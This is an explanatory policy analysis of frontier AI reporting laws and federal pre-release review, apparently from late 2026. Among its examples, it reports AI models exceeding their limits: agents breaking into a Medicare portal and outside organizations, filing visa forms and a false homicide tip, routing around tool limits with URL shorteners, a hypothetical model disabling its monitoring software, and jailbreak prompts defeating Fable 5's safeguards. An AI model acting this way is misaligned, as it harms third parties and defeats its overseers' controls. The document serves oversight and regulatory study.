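South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems whose total training compute reaches 10²⁶ operations, a threshold set by presidential decree. The decree also sets conditions about how advanced the technology is and how seriously the system could affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Companies responsible for such systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A large foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local agent to submit the results for it.

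Because of the added conditions, the duty may cover very few companies. When the Act took effect, Korean officials said they knew of no model that met the whole test. A developer whose system exceeds 10²⁶ operations might still argue that it does not pose a serious enough risk. A provider in Europe can make a similar argument, but its model keeps its systemic-risk classification unless the Commission accepts the argument.

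### One model from plan to release

Suppose Curlew, a San Francisco company with $2 billion in annual revenue, already has one frontier model. It has signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code, sells its products in Europe and South Korea, and has filed disclosure statements in New York and Illinois. On January 11, 2027, its managers approve a new general-purpose model that will take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. They intend to sell it in all of the company's markets.

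Curlew now knows that the model will pass the EU threshold, so it has to notify the Commission by January 25. It doesn't have to tell any of the three states. Training starts on March 1 and runs for 120 days at a steady 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day. Its running total passes 10²⁵ operations on March 4 and 10²⁶ on April 9. If Curlew had wrongly waited until the model met the EU threshold, it might have sent its notice as late as March 18.

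Training ends on June 28, and Curlew's engineers begin using the model on July 5. On July 20, the safety team completes an assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use and concludes that the model can sometimes disable the software that monitors it. Because the assessment falls in the third quarter, Curlew has until October 30 to send its summary under New York's guidance. The company releases the model on October 20, before the summary is due.

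| Point in 2027 | EU | California | New York | Illinois | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 11: decision to train | Notice to the Commission by January 25 | Nothing about this model | Nothing about this model | Nothing about this model | Nothing |
| March 1: training starts | Documentation, sent only on request | Nothing about this model | Nothing about this model | Nothing about this model | Nothing yet |
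| July 5: internal use starts | No further routine report | Confidential summary to Cal OES, every three months or on Curlew's own schedule | Confidential summary to DIGIT by October 30 | Confidential summary to the state agency, every three months or on an agreed schedule | Results of risk measures to the ministry, if the system qualifies |
| October 20: public release | Model report to the AI Office; public summary of training content | Public transparency report | Public transparency report | Public transparency report with machine-readable summaries | Results of risk measures, if the system qualifies |
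| After release | Updated model report, generally within six months | Further summaries; new public report after a substantial modification | Same as California | Same as California | Continuing risk measures |

New York might not receive the July finding until 102 days after the safety team reached it, which is ten days after the model's public release. Curlew's transparency report might mention the finding earlier, since it has to summarize the risk assessments made under the framework. The company would have to report sooner only if the event also met the definition of a critical safety incident, and discovering a dangerous ability in a test usually wouldn't.

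If Curlew had first offered the model to 30 banks in August, the public reports would have been due then. Under New York law, a model is deployed once any third party can use it, even if the public can't. Giving the model to an outside laboratory mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so a company can have outsiders test a model for months without publishing anything about it.

### What officials get that the public does not

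At release, the European rules mainly require disclosure to the regulator, while the American state laws require it to the public. Curlew must give the AI Office its unredacted framework and full model report, but the Code requires it to publish summaries of them only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. In the states, regulators and the public get the same framework and transparency report. Curlew can redact both documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years, but it doesn't have to send the full text to the state.

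Confidential reports can contain details that would be dangerous to publish, such as the exact prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Officials who see only the redacted version may not be able to tell whether the safeguards work. But if a report is secret, nobody outside the agency can notice if it lacks detail or if officials have ignored it. Publication can help, as in the OpenAI dispute, when a small watchdog group examined a new release within days.

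A full report to officials and a meaningful public summary would together provide both benefits, but neither the Code nor the state laws quite achieve this. Under the Code's condition for publishing summaries, a company could decide that none is needed. The state laws guarantee a public document but don't require a fuller version for officials.

Confidential information may also stay with the office that first receives it. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share these reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would be most useful to states without a frontier AI law, which otherwise depend on what companies choose to publish.

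### Models that never reach the public

A company may never release its most capable model, perhaps because it wants to keep the model to speed up its own research or decides that the model is too dangerous to sell. None of the three states would then require a transparency report, because they require one only when a model is deployed. The confidential summaries would be the only routine reports about the model's risks.

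A well-funded startup below the revenue threshold wouldn't owe even those. If it used its model only internally, it would owe no routine reports in any of the three states. Officials might not hear of the model until the company noticed and reported a critical safety incident.

European law is less clear about such models. Article 52 sets an early deadline for the notice, but the Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Recital 97 adds that a developer's own model can count as being on the market when it is part of a product the developer sells. It excludes models used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a company's commercial chatbot might be essential to that product, but one that only runs experiments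 for the company's researchers probably isn't, even if it is more capable.

These gaps matter because a model can cause harm without being released. The visa applications described earlier came from a model under test. They would have appeared in a quarterly summary only if Anthropic had treated them as relevant to an assessment of catastrophic risk, which seems unlikely for 20 incomplete forms.

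State legislatures could close much of the gap by requiring a short report when a developer starts using a frontier model extensively inside the company. Large developers must already explain in their frameworks how they review risks before taking that step, so sending the result to the state would add little work. They also already give the same offices confidential summaries of internal use, which weakens any objection that the report would reveal a product months before its launch. Legislators would have to apply this duty to every frontier developer, regardless of revenue, to cover the well-funded startup as well.

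## What must be reported after an incident, and how fast

An incident-reporting rule has to define which events companies must report and how soon. California, New York and the European Union set firm deadlines but define incidents narrowly, mostly by the harm they have already done. In October 2026 the SI Force instead demanded immediate reports without defining an incident. That demand followed an Anthropic model's visa applications, and Australia's law was proposed after an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal. Neither case appears to have met the definition of an incident in any of the AI laws then in force.

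### Critical safety incidents in the American states

SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

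Each of these except deception requires actual harm, though the amount varies widely. A loss of control counts if it injures one person, but a catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 requires developers to report the theft of model weights only if someone gets hurt as a result. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in the country, the developer would not have to tell Cal OES. The thief could remove the model's safeguards and use it for years before anyone died, and by then it might be impossible to trace the death to the theft. Officials would have the best chance of limiting the damage right after the theft, when the law does not require a report.

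The clause on deception is the only one that can give an early warning. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior," so a developer doesn't have to file a report every time its red team gets a model to deceive. Curlew, the invented company in the previous section, found that its model could sometimes disable the software that monitored it. Curlew would have no incident to report if the model did this only in a test meant to provoke it, but probably would if the model did it during ordinary programming work and hid it from the engineers.

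New York's original RAISE Act was broader than California's list. It covered the theft or escape of weights, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Developers had to report these events if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The 2026 amendment closely followed California's list, so New York lost most of these early reports. According to The Paypers, Illinois's requirements are also similar to California's.

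### Serious incidents in Europe

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay." An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious harm to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

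The word "indirectly" broadens this considerably. If a model in a hospital's software recommended a wrong dose and a patient died after a nurse gave it, the model's provider might have to report the death. California would require a report only if the death resulted from a loss of control or one of the other listed events, and a wrong dose recommendation is hard to describe that way.

The Act doesn't say how long a due delay is. The Code of Practice supplies deadlines for the companies that sign its safety chapter:

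| Result of the incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

Companies have longer to report a death than a cybersecurity breach, perhaps because a breach may still be spreading when they find it, so a warning can prevent further damage, while it may take time to work out whether a model contributed to a death. The Code's category for breaches also covers the thefts of model weights that SB 53 leaves out.

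After the first report, signatories must send an update at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

### When the clock starts

In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public health agency, within 24 hours. This urgent warning need not go through Cal OES.

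The report to Cal OES can be brief. It must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use. A developer could write this in an afternoon, which leaves most of the 15 days for finding out what happened.

New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 started the clock when a developer learned of an incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the final deal that December, she said the clock would start when a company determines that an incident occurred. These starting points could be weeks apart, because a company might take that long to decide whether a suspected incident qualifies. A developer can avoid the problem by counting from its first well-founded suspicion. The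 Paypers gives no separate deadline for Illinois.

Under the European Code, the reporting period starts when a company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be well after the victim notices the incident. For example, a power company might know immediately that an attacker had shut down its network, but the developer of the model the attacker used might not learn of the model's involvement until weeks later.

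These deadlines all depend on what the developer knows, so they don't limit the time between an event and its discovery. In another case that Anthropic disclosed in October, its Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police on July 18. Anthropic found the submission on September 28, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, and told the police in early October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable." Because discovery alone took 72 days, a 24-hour reporting deadline would have shortened the delay by only about a week.

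A company that monitors its models badly will have fewer incidents to report and can still meet every deadline. A law could address this by requiring companies to keep logs and review them on a schedule, or by starting the clock when a reasonably careful company would have noticed the incident. Scheduled reviews would be easier to enforce, because officials would not have to argue about what a careful company would have noticed.

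### The Medicare breach and the visa applications

The OpenAI agent reached non-public files in the Medicare portal in June 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on September 10. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, puts the breach on June 18, 84 days before OpenAI told the government.

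Neither New York's nor California's definition of a reportable incident covers the breach, because there is no report that it injured anyone or did damage on a catastrophic scale. Had the deadlines applied, OpenAI would have missed New York's, since even if it discovered the breach on the last day of August, it gave notice ten days later. It would have met California's only if it had discovered the breach on August 26 or later. SB 53 would have required a report to Cal OES but not to the organization the model broke into, so Australia would have had to rely on California to pass the news on.

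In the visa case, an unreleased Anthropic model submitted one application in May and 19 in August, according to a State Department official cited in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The practice form had sometimes failed to load, and the model had sometimes closed it by accident, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. Anthropic discovered the problem in late September and contacted the department on October 8.

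If Anthropic found the applications on September 28, the day of the police tip, it reported them ten days later. That would have been within California's 15-day deadline but a week past New York's 72-hour deadline. But the definitions matter more here than the deadlines, as the table shows.

| Rule | What the event would have to involve | Do the visa applications qualify? | In force in October 2026? |
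|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Injury, a materialized catastrophic risk, or deception of the developer that shows increased catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | No | No, starts January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California | Probably not | No, starts in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rights law, or a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably not | Yes, though the Code is voluntary |
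| SI Force demand | An "incident" involving a company's model | Yes | Demanded on October 9, with no stated penalty |
| Federal guidance of October 16 | Significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls | Probably | Voluntary, and published a week after the disclosure |

California's clause on deception comes closest to applying. It excludes tests designed to elicit deception, but this test was not designed to do that, so the exclusion would not apply. But nothing in the published accounts suggests that the model was trying to deceive Anthropic, and 20 incomplete forms do not show a greater risk of mass casualties. It is also unknown whether this research model used enough compute to count as a frontier model.

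New York's original definition came closer to covering the incident, since it included a model acting on its own in ways nobody had requested. Anthropic could still have argued, probably successfully, that the forms were not evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

The EU's AI Act probably wouldn't require a report, because the model was unreleased and the Act generally doesn't apply to testing before a model goes on the market. Even if the model had been released, an unwanted form submitted on an American website would be neither serious harm nor a breach of EU law. A report could be required if a model sent false applications to a European consulate in the names of real people, because that might infringe their data-protection rights.

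More serious events can fall outside the state definitions too. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. According to Mint, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the models connected to the public internet. If those break-ins injured nobody, they were probably not critical safety incidents under California's definition, even though a state emergency office would surely want to know about a model that breaks into real companies by mistake.

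### The SI Force's demand

On October 9, the day after Anthropic contacted the State Department, the SI Force's leaders issued their statement that companies "must immediately disclose" incidents. Curi and colleagues, who published the full text, say the statement departed from an approach that had been voluntary "at least in name."

The statement leaves out most of what a company would need to comply. It does not define an incident, so it could cover anything from a power failure caused by a model to a chatbot giving bad legal advice. It applies to "all SI companies," with no threshold for compute or revenue. "Immediately" could mean immediately after the event or after its discovery. The statement also gives no address or form for reports, cites no statute and names no penalty.

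The task force called for wider disclosure than the state laws require. It told Anthropic that it expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public," as well as remedies for anyone harmed. Such transparency lets affected organizations check their own systems, which a confidential report to a state office does not.

Anthropic partly met this in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report published the same day. The report says that the company briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It did not name most of the affected organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. "Full transparency" to the public can conflict with protecting a victim whose website still has the flaw that a model exploited, and the task force did not say which should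 come first.

According to MeriTalk, the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications on October 17 as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting requirements. If it was still considering them then, the October 9 statement that disclosure was mandatory probably had not created any.

Emil Michael's job is to supply the missing procedure. According to Stan, Michael's reporting system is supposed to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) and other problems. That includes both misuse by users, as in a jailbreak, and cases where the model goes wrong without being misused, as in the visa case. Jailbreaks are far more common than such failures, so a duty to report every one immediately would be unworkable.

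Michael was still working on the protocols with companies on November 12. The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due on February 1, 2027 if the period began with its creation on October 4, or on February 12 if it began with the adoption of its charter on October 15. New York's 72-hour rule will take effect before either date.

A finished federal protocol could also change what developers must report to California. SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and a developer can then follow the federal standard instead. The October 9 statement is very unlikely to qualify because it does not yet have written standards to compare with California's.

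### The federal definition of a control incident

NIST, NSA and CISA published the most careful federal definition so far in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a week after the SI Force's statement. The document defines an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator has imposed to limit the task or ensure human oversight. An event counts even if it affects no one outside the company.

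This definition is based on what the model did, not how much damage resulted. It fits the visa applications well, because the model left the practice environment that defined its task without being told to. The definition also covers the Philadelphia tip because it includes "implicit" policies. Anthropic's instructions in that test barred steps such as logging in but did not forbid submitting forms. A company relying only on its explicit rules could have argued that the model broke none of them, but anyone running a routine test would understand that the model was not allowed to invent a witness to a murder.

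"Significant" is the word most open to dispute. Anthropic reported that several models had used URL-shortening services to get around length limits in one of its tools, which exist partly to block attacks. Nobody had instructed the models to do this, and it got past a control, but a company could reasonably call it trivial. The agencies list severity scores as an area for future work, so for now each company decides what counts as significant.

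"Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* frames the question as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. The distinction is useful to engineers, because the two problems need different fixes, but less useful to the victim, whose files are exposed either way. It may also be hard to apply in the first few hours, when a company knows that its agent broke into a server but not why. A rule based on this definition should let a company report first and establish the cause later.

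Under the guidance, companies should meet their existing legal duties, including any to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA. They should also voluntarily share information about control incidents with NIST and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, and tell the public "as early as feasible" where appropriate. The guidance also recommends a channel through which outsiders can report to the company. This could help the company discover incidents sooner, since a website's owner may notice strange traffic long before the developer reads its logs. But an owner who receives 20 incomplete forms has no obvious way to know that an AI model sent them, or which developer to contact.

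The Mitiga executive objects in TechRadar that the guidance is written for developers and offers little help to the organizations their agents break into. The guidance does include a practice on coordinating with affected parties, but it is still a checklist for developers. The staff of a government website would need separate advice on how to recognize an agent and preserve the evidence.

On November 2, NIST published *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The agency plans to update its standard manual on responding to cybersecurity incidents. It is considering one part on attacks against AI systems and possibly another on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. It also plans to examine what AI incident reports should contain. Michael's protocol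 could use this work, but companies don't have to follow NIST's manuals.

### Australia's review and proposed law

Australia's government called the Medicare breach unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. On November 10, it released its plan for a new law and the recommendations of a review led by the prime minister's department. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an article by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, describes the plan and the recommendations.

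The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is to consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of "misaligned behaviour and agentic cyber incidents." Misaligned behavior means a model acting against its developer's or user's intentions, so the visa applications could be reportable even though nobody broke into anything. If Australia adopted this wording, its definition would be wider than that of any of the American states or the EU. It would be close to the definition in the federal guidance, but would have legal force.

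The announcement says only that companies will have to notify the government of incidents "rapidly." Piper Alderman points out that the government has not yet settled what counts as an incident, how fast "rapidly" is, or which companies the law will cover. The review also recommended exploring protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities.

The proposed law would also require companies to maintain security controls during development. If those controls include monitoring what agents do on the internet, they could shorten a delay like the one in the Medicare case more than a reporting deadline would. Even under New York's 72-hour deadline, with the breach discovered in mid-August, the government would have learned of it about two months after the agent got in.

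### Fast reports and accurate ones

A report written within hours of an incident will often be wrong because the company may not yet know which model was responsible, how many systems it reached or whether it is still active. Officials who act on a mistaken report might warn the wrong organization or take a working service offline, and a public mistake can be hard to correct.

Reporting late usually does more harm than reporting too early. According to the TechRadar article, Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. If the deadline runs only from confirmation, a company can investigate for as long as it likes without being late. Meanwhile, the victim keeps using a system that may still be open to attack.

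Most of the conflict disappears if a company can report in stages, sending a few lines marked as provisional within a day or two and the full account when it has one. The European Code works this way, and European data-protection law has long set a 72-hour deadline for reporting personal-data breaches while allowing details to follow later. But under SB 53, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one but doesn't have to, so Cal OES could be left with an account that the company knows is incomplete.

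Even a very fast report will rarely stop an incident in progress, so the developer must be the one to shut down the agent. Participants in NIST's workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk. A quick report lets other people protect themselves, so the deadline should depend on whether anyone is still at risk. If an agent holds stolen passwords to a hospital's network, the developer should report it by phone within the hour. A careful report after ten days did little harm in the case of 20 visa forms that the State Department never processed. Officials were still right to want it sooner, because in September nobody outside Anthropic could have known how minor the case was.

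### Near misses and overload

The October guidance defines a near miss as an event that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but did not become one. If a network filter had blocked the visa forms before they left Anthropic's computers, that would have been a near miss. Hoefer argues that near-miss reports are valuable because they can show what nearly fails repeatedly, rather than what failed once in an accident.

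The Philadelphia tip is a good argument for collecting reports of incidents that injure no one. The police website flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached the department's Real-Time Crime Center. If it had, and officers had injured someone while following it up, the event might have been a critical safety incident under California law, assuming that the model counted as a frontier model and a court saw the submission as a loss of control. The model would have done the same thing in both cases, but under a law that counts only injuries, the duty to report would depend on whether the spam filter caught the tip.

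The numbers so far are too small to support the objection that reports would overwhelm officials. The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimates the true number at over 80. One analyst could read that many. But these are events that companies chose to publish, and about half of them reached an outside party. Blocked attempts are probably much more common, since a company may run agents on thousands of tasks a day and a model can try the same forbidden shortcut every time.

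A separate report for each attempt would be useless, and a cautious company might send thousands to protect itself. A better rule would require individual reports when an agent affects an outsider or does something new, and a monthly count of familiar attempts that the controls stopped. Officials could use a sudden rise in the count to decide where to look. The European Code has a modest version of this rule. A report on a serious incident must include related patterns, such as data on near misses, but a company without a serious incident doesn't have to send such data.

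NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, distinguishes incident reporting, a formal notification to a designated authority, from information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments. Near misses fit information sharing better, because other developers can use them to fix the same weakness. Companies would also need some assurance that a high count of near misses would not be held against them, because the developer with the best monitoring will catch the most and will probably look like the most dangerous one for the first few years.

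## How US federal agencies choose models for review before release

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary process in which federal agencies can test a model before its developer releases it. Agencies use a classified test of cyberattack ability to select models, and the White House has kept most of the other rules private. Also in June, before those rules existed, the government took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market and persuaded OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

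### A classified test of cyber capability

The order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model." The director of the NSA makes the decision, but must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the director of CISA. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that this gives the final say to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST. The director sets the threshold and probably also designates each model, though the order's wording doesn't settle the second point.

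The order has no threshold for compute or revenue, so a small model could qualify if it was good enough at hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service points out that the order doesn't define "covered models". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes them as general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, which may turn out to be true in practice.

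The order also doesn't specify whether agencies should test a model with its safeguards switched on. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. A test of the underlying model would give both the same score, even though Fable 5 would give an ordinary user far less help with an attack.

### From a developer's offer to a wider release

The process starts when a developer asks the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies. The table follows the model from there.

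| Step | What the order provides | What remains unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Developer offers a model | Developers may ask whether it qualifies | How finished the model must be and what the company must hand over |
| Agencies test it | Classified benchmark of cyber capability | The tests, the threshold and how long testing takes |
| NSA director decides | Consultation with other officials | The standard of evidence, and whether the developer gets reasons or can appeal |
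| Government gets access | Up to 30 days, with protection for confidential information and intellectual property | When the period starts and whether officials can extend it |
| Trusted partners get access | Developer and government select them together | The criteria, the names and whether foreign governments qualify |
| Developer releases the model widely | No license required under this part of the order | How long the model stays with trusted partners and what ends that phase |

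A developer whose model falls below the threshold has no further duties under the order. The benchmark measures how capable a model is, not whether it is safe to release, so reaching the threshold doesn't mean that the model has failed. The order sets no safety standard that a covered model must meet, and it gives agencies no new power to stop a release if they find a serious problem.

Trusted partners are organizations, such as those running power grids or banks, that get a covered model early. Early access is meant to let them find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers have a model as good. The government gets its 30 days before the developer releases the model to these partners, so the public may wait considerably longer. The order sets no limit on how long a model can stay with the partners.

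An earlier draft gave the government 90 days. Trump abandoned that draft in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the shorter period as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

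Section 3 of the order, which contains the review process, states at the end that nothing in "this section" authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. That statement doesn't cover powers that agencies have under other laws, and section 5 expressly preserves those powers. The Commerce Department used one of them against Anthropic ten days later.

The framework meant to fill in the details was complete by its August 1 deadline, a White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order called for designing it "with AI developers," but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on August 4, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed it that day, Forlini (2026)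 reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The administration had still not published the framework on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders did not know which models it covers.

### The earlier agreements with NIST

Federal testing of unreleased models began before the order. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give NIST access to "major new models" before and after public release. The NIST unit that does this testing was then called the AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

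These voluntary agreements cover a company's major new models, whether or not the models have scored high on a cyber test. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. Meta was not among the five companies that had signed by May.

The order doesn't mention the agreements, and it gives NIST a consulting role in a process led by other agencies. In practice, the agreements and the order's process overlap. Semafor reported that the new framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way, and CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards in June while the framework was still being prepared.

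However, the public may learn less than before. Soon after Trump signed the order, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Gizmodo describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much of the work to make public.

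### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. The same day, it gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of organizations in Project Glasswing, its program for cyber defenders. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a government order to cut off every foreign national from both models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

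An official told Axios that the administration had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, as quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to a single company that it needs a license for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is an export regulation about the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain American technology. The other is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic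 warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

Neither ground is likely to support so broad an order. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this a considerable stretch, because a user receives the model's answers but never sees its weights or source code. Commerce could reply that a foreign company can collect enough answers to train a copy. But the essay points out that giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code is not an export under the export rules, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. According to Mayer Brown, BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud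 software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. On June 23, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

### The evidence against Fable 5

In his letter, Lutnick warned that foreign military intelligence services might use the models, but he did not give the facts behind that judgment. On June 18, members of Congress asked Commerce for those facts in a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires before Commerce identifies an emerging technology.

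Anthropic said on June 12 that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Its later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), gives the fullest account of that evidence. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. It found that many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it. If that is right, the Amazon result revealed a gap in the safeguards but did not show that the gap gave attackers anything new. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion. The government may have had other evidence or worried that the same technique would work on more dangerous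 tasks.

The controls ended in two stages. On June 26, Lutnick lifted the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations. His letter cited "significant progress" and a commitment from Anthropic to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back before Fable 5. This order makes sense if the concern is who can use a model, because the government knew every organization on the list, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

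On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to major models, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for tests.

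The controls lasted 18 days, from June 12 to June 30, but users did not get the models back until July 1, so sources differ on whether the suspension lasted 18 or 19 days.

This case suggests that early access does not always prevent surprises. Before the release, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. Commerce still ordered the suspension three days after the release because of a finding from another company.

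### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed the government what GPT-5.6 could do before launching it on June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. The company had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it started with a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were, according to the announcement quoted by the Center for American Progress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" on social media. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch.

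No published rule explains those 12 days. The framework was more than a month from completion when OpenAI agreed to limit the release. The order's 30-day period ends when trusted partners get a model, and GPT-5.6's partners already had it. The order sets no time limit for the phase that follows. In its announcement, OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step" while the company and the administration worked out a repeatable process.

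The Center for American Progress argues that the two cases amount to a licensing system without a law behind it. OpenAI agreed to a request and, as far as is known, was not ordered to comply, so it could legally have gone ahead. But Anthropic had reportedly refused a similar request that month and then lost the use of its models for 18 days. Even if the Amazon report was the real reason for the letter, any developer deciding whether to refuse would have to consider what happened to Anthropic. The order is voluntary, but OpenAI therefore had less freedom to refuse in late June than that word suggests.

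### What a voluntary review can miss

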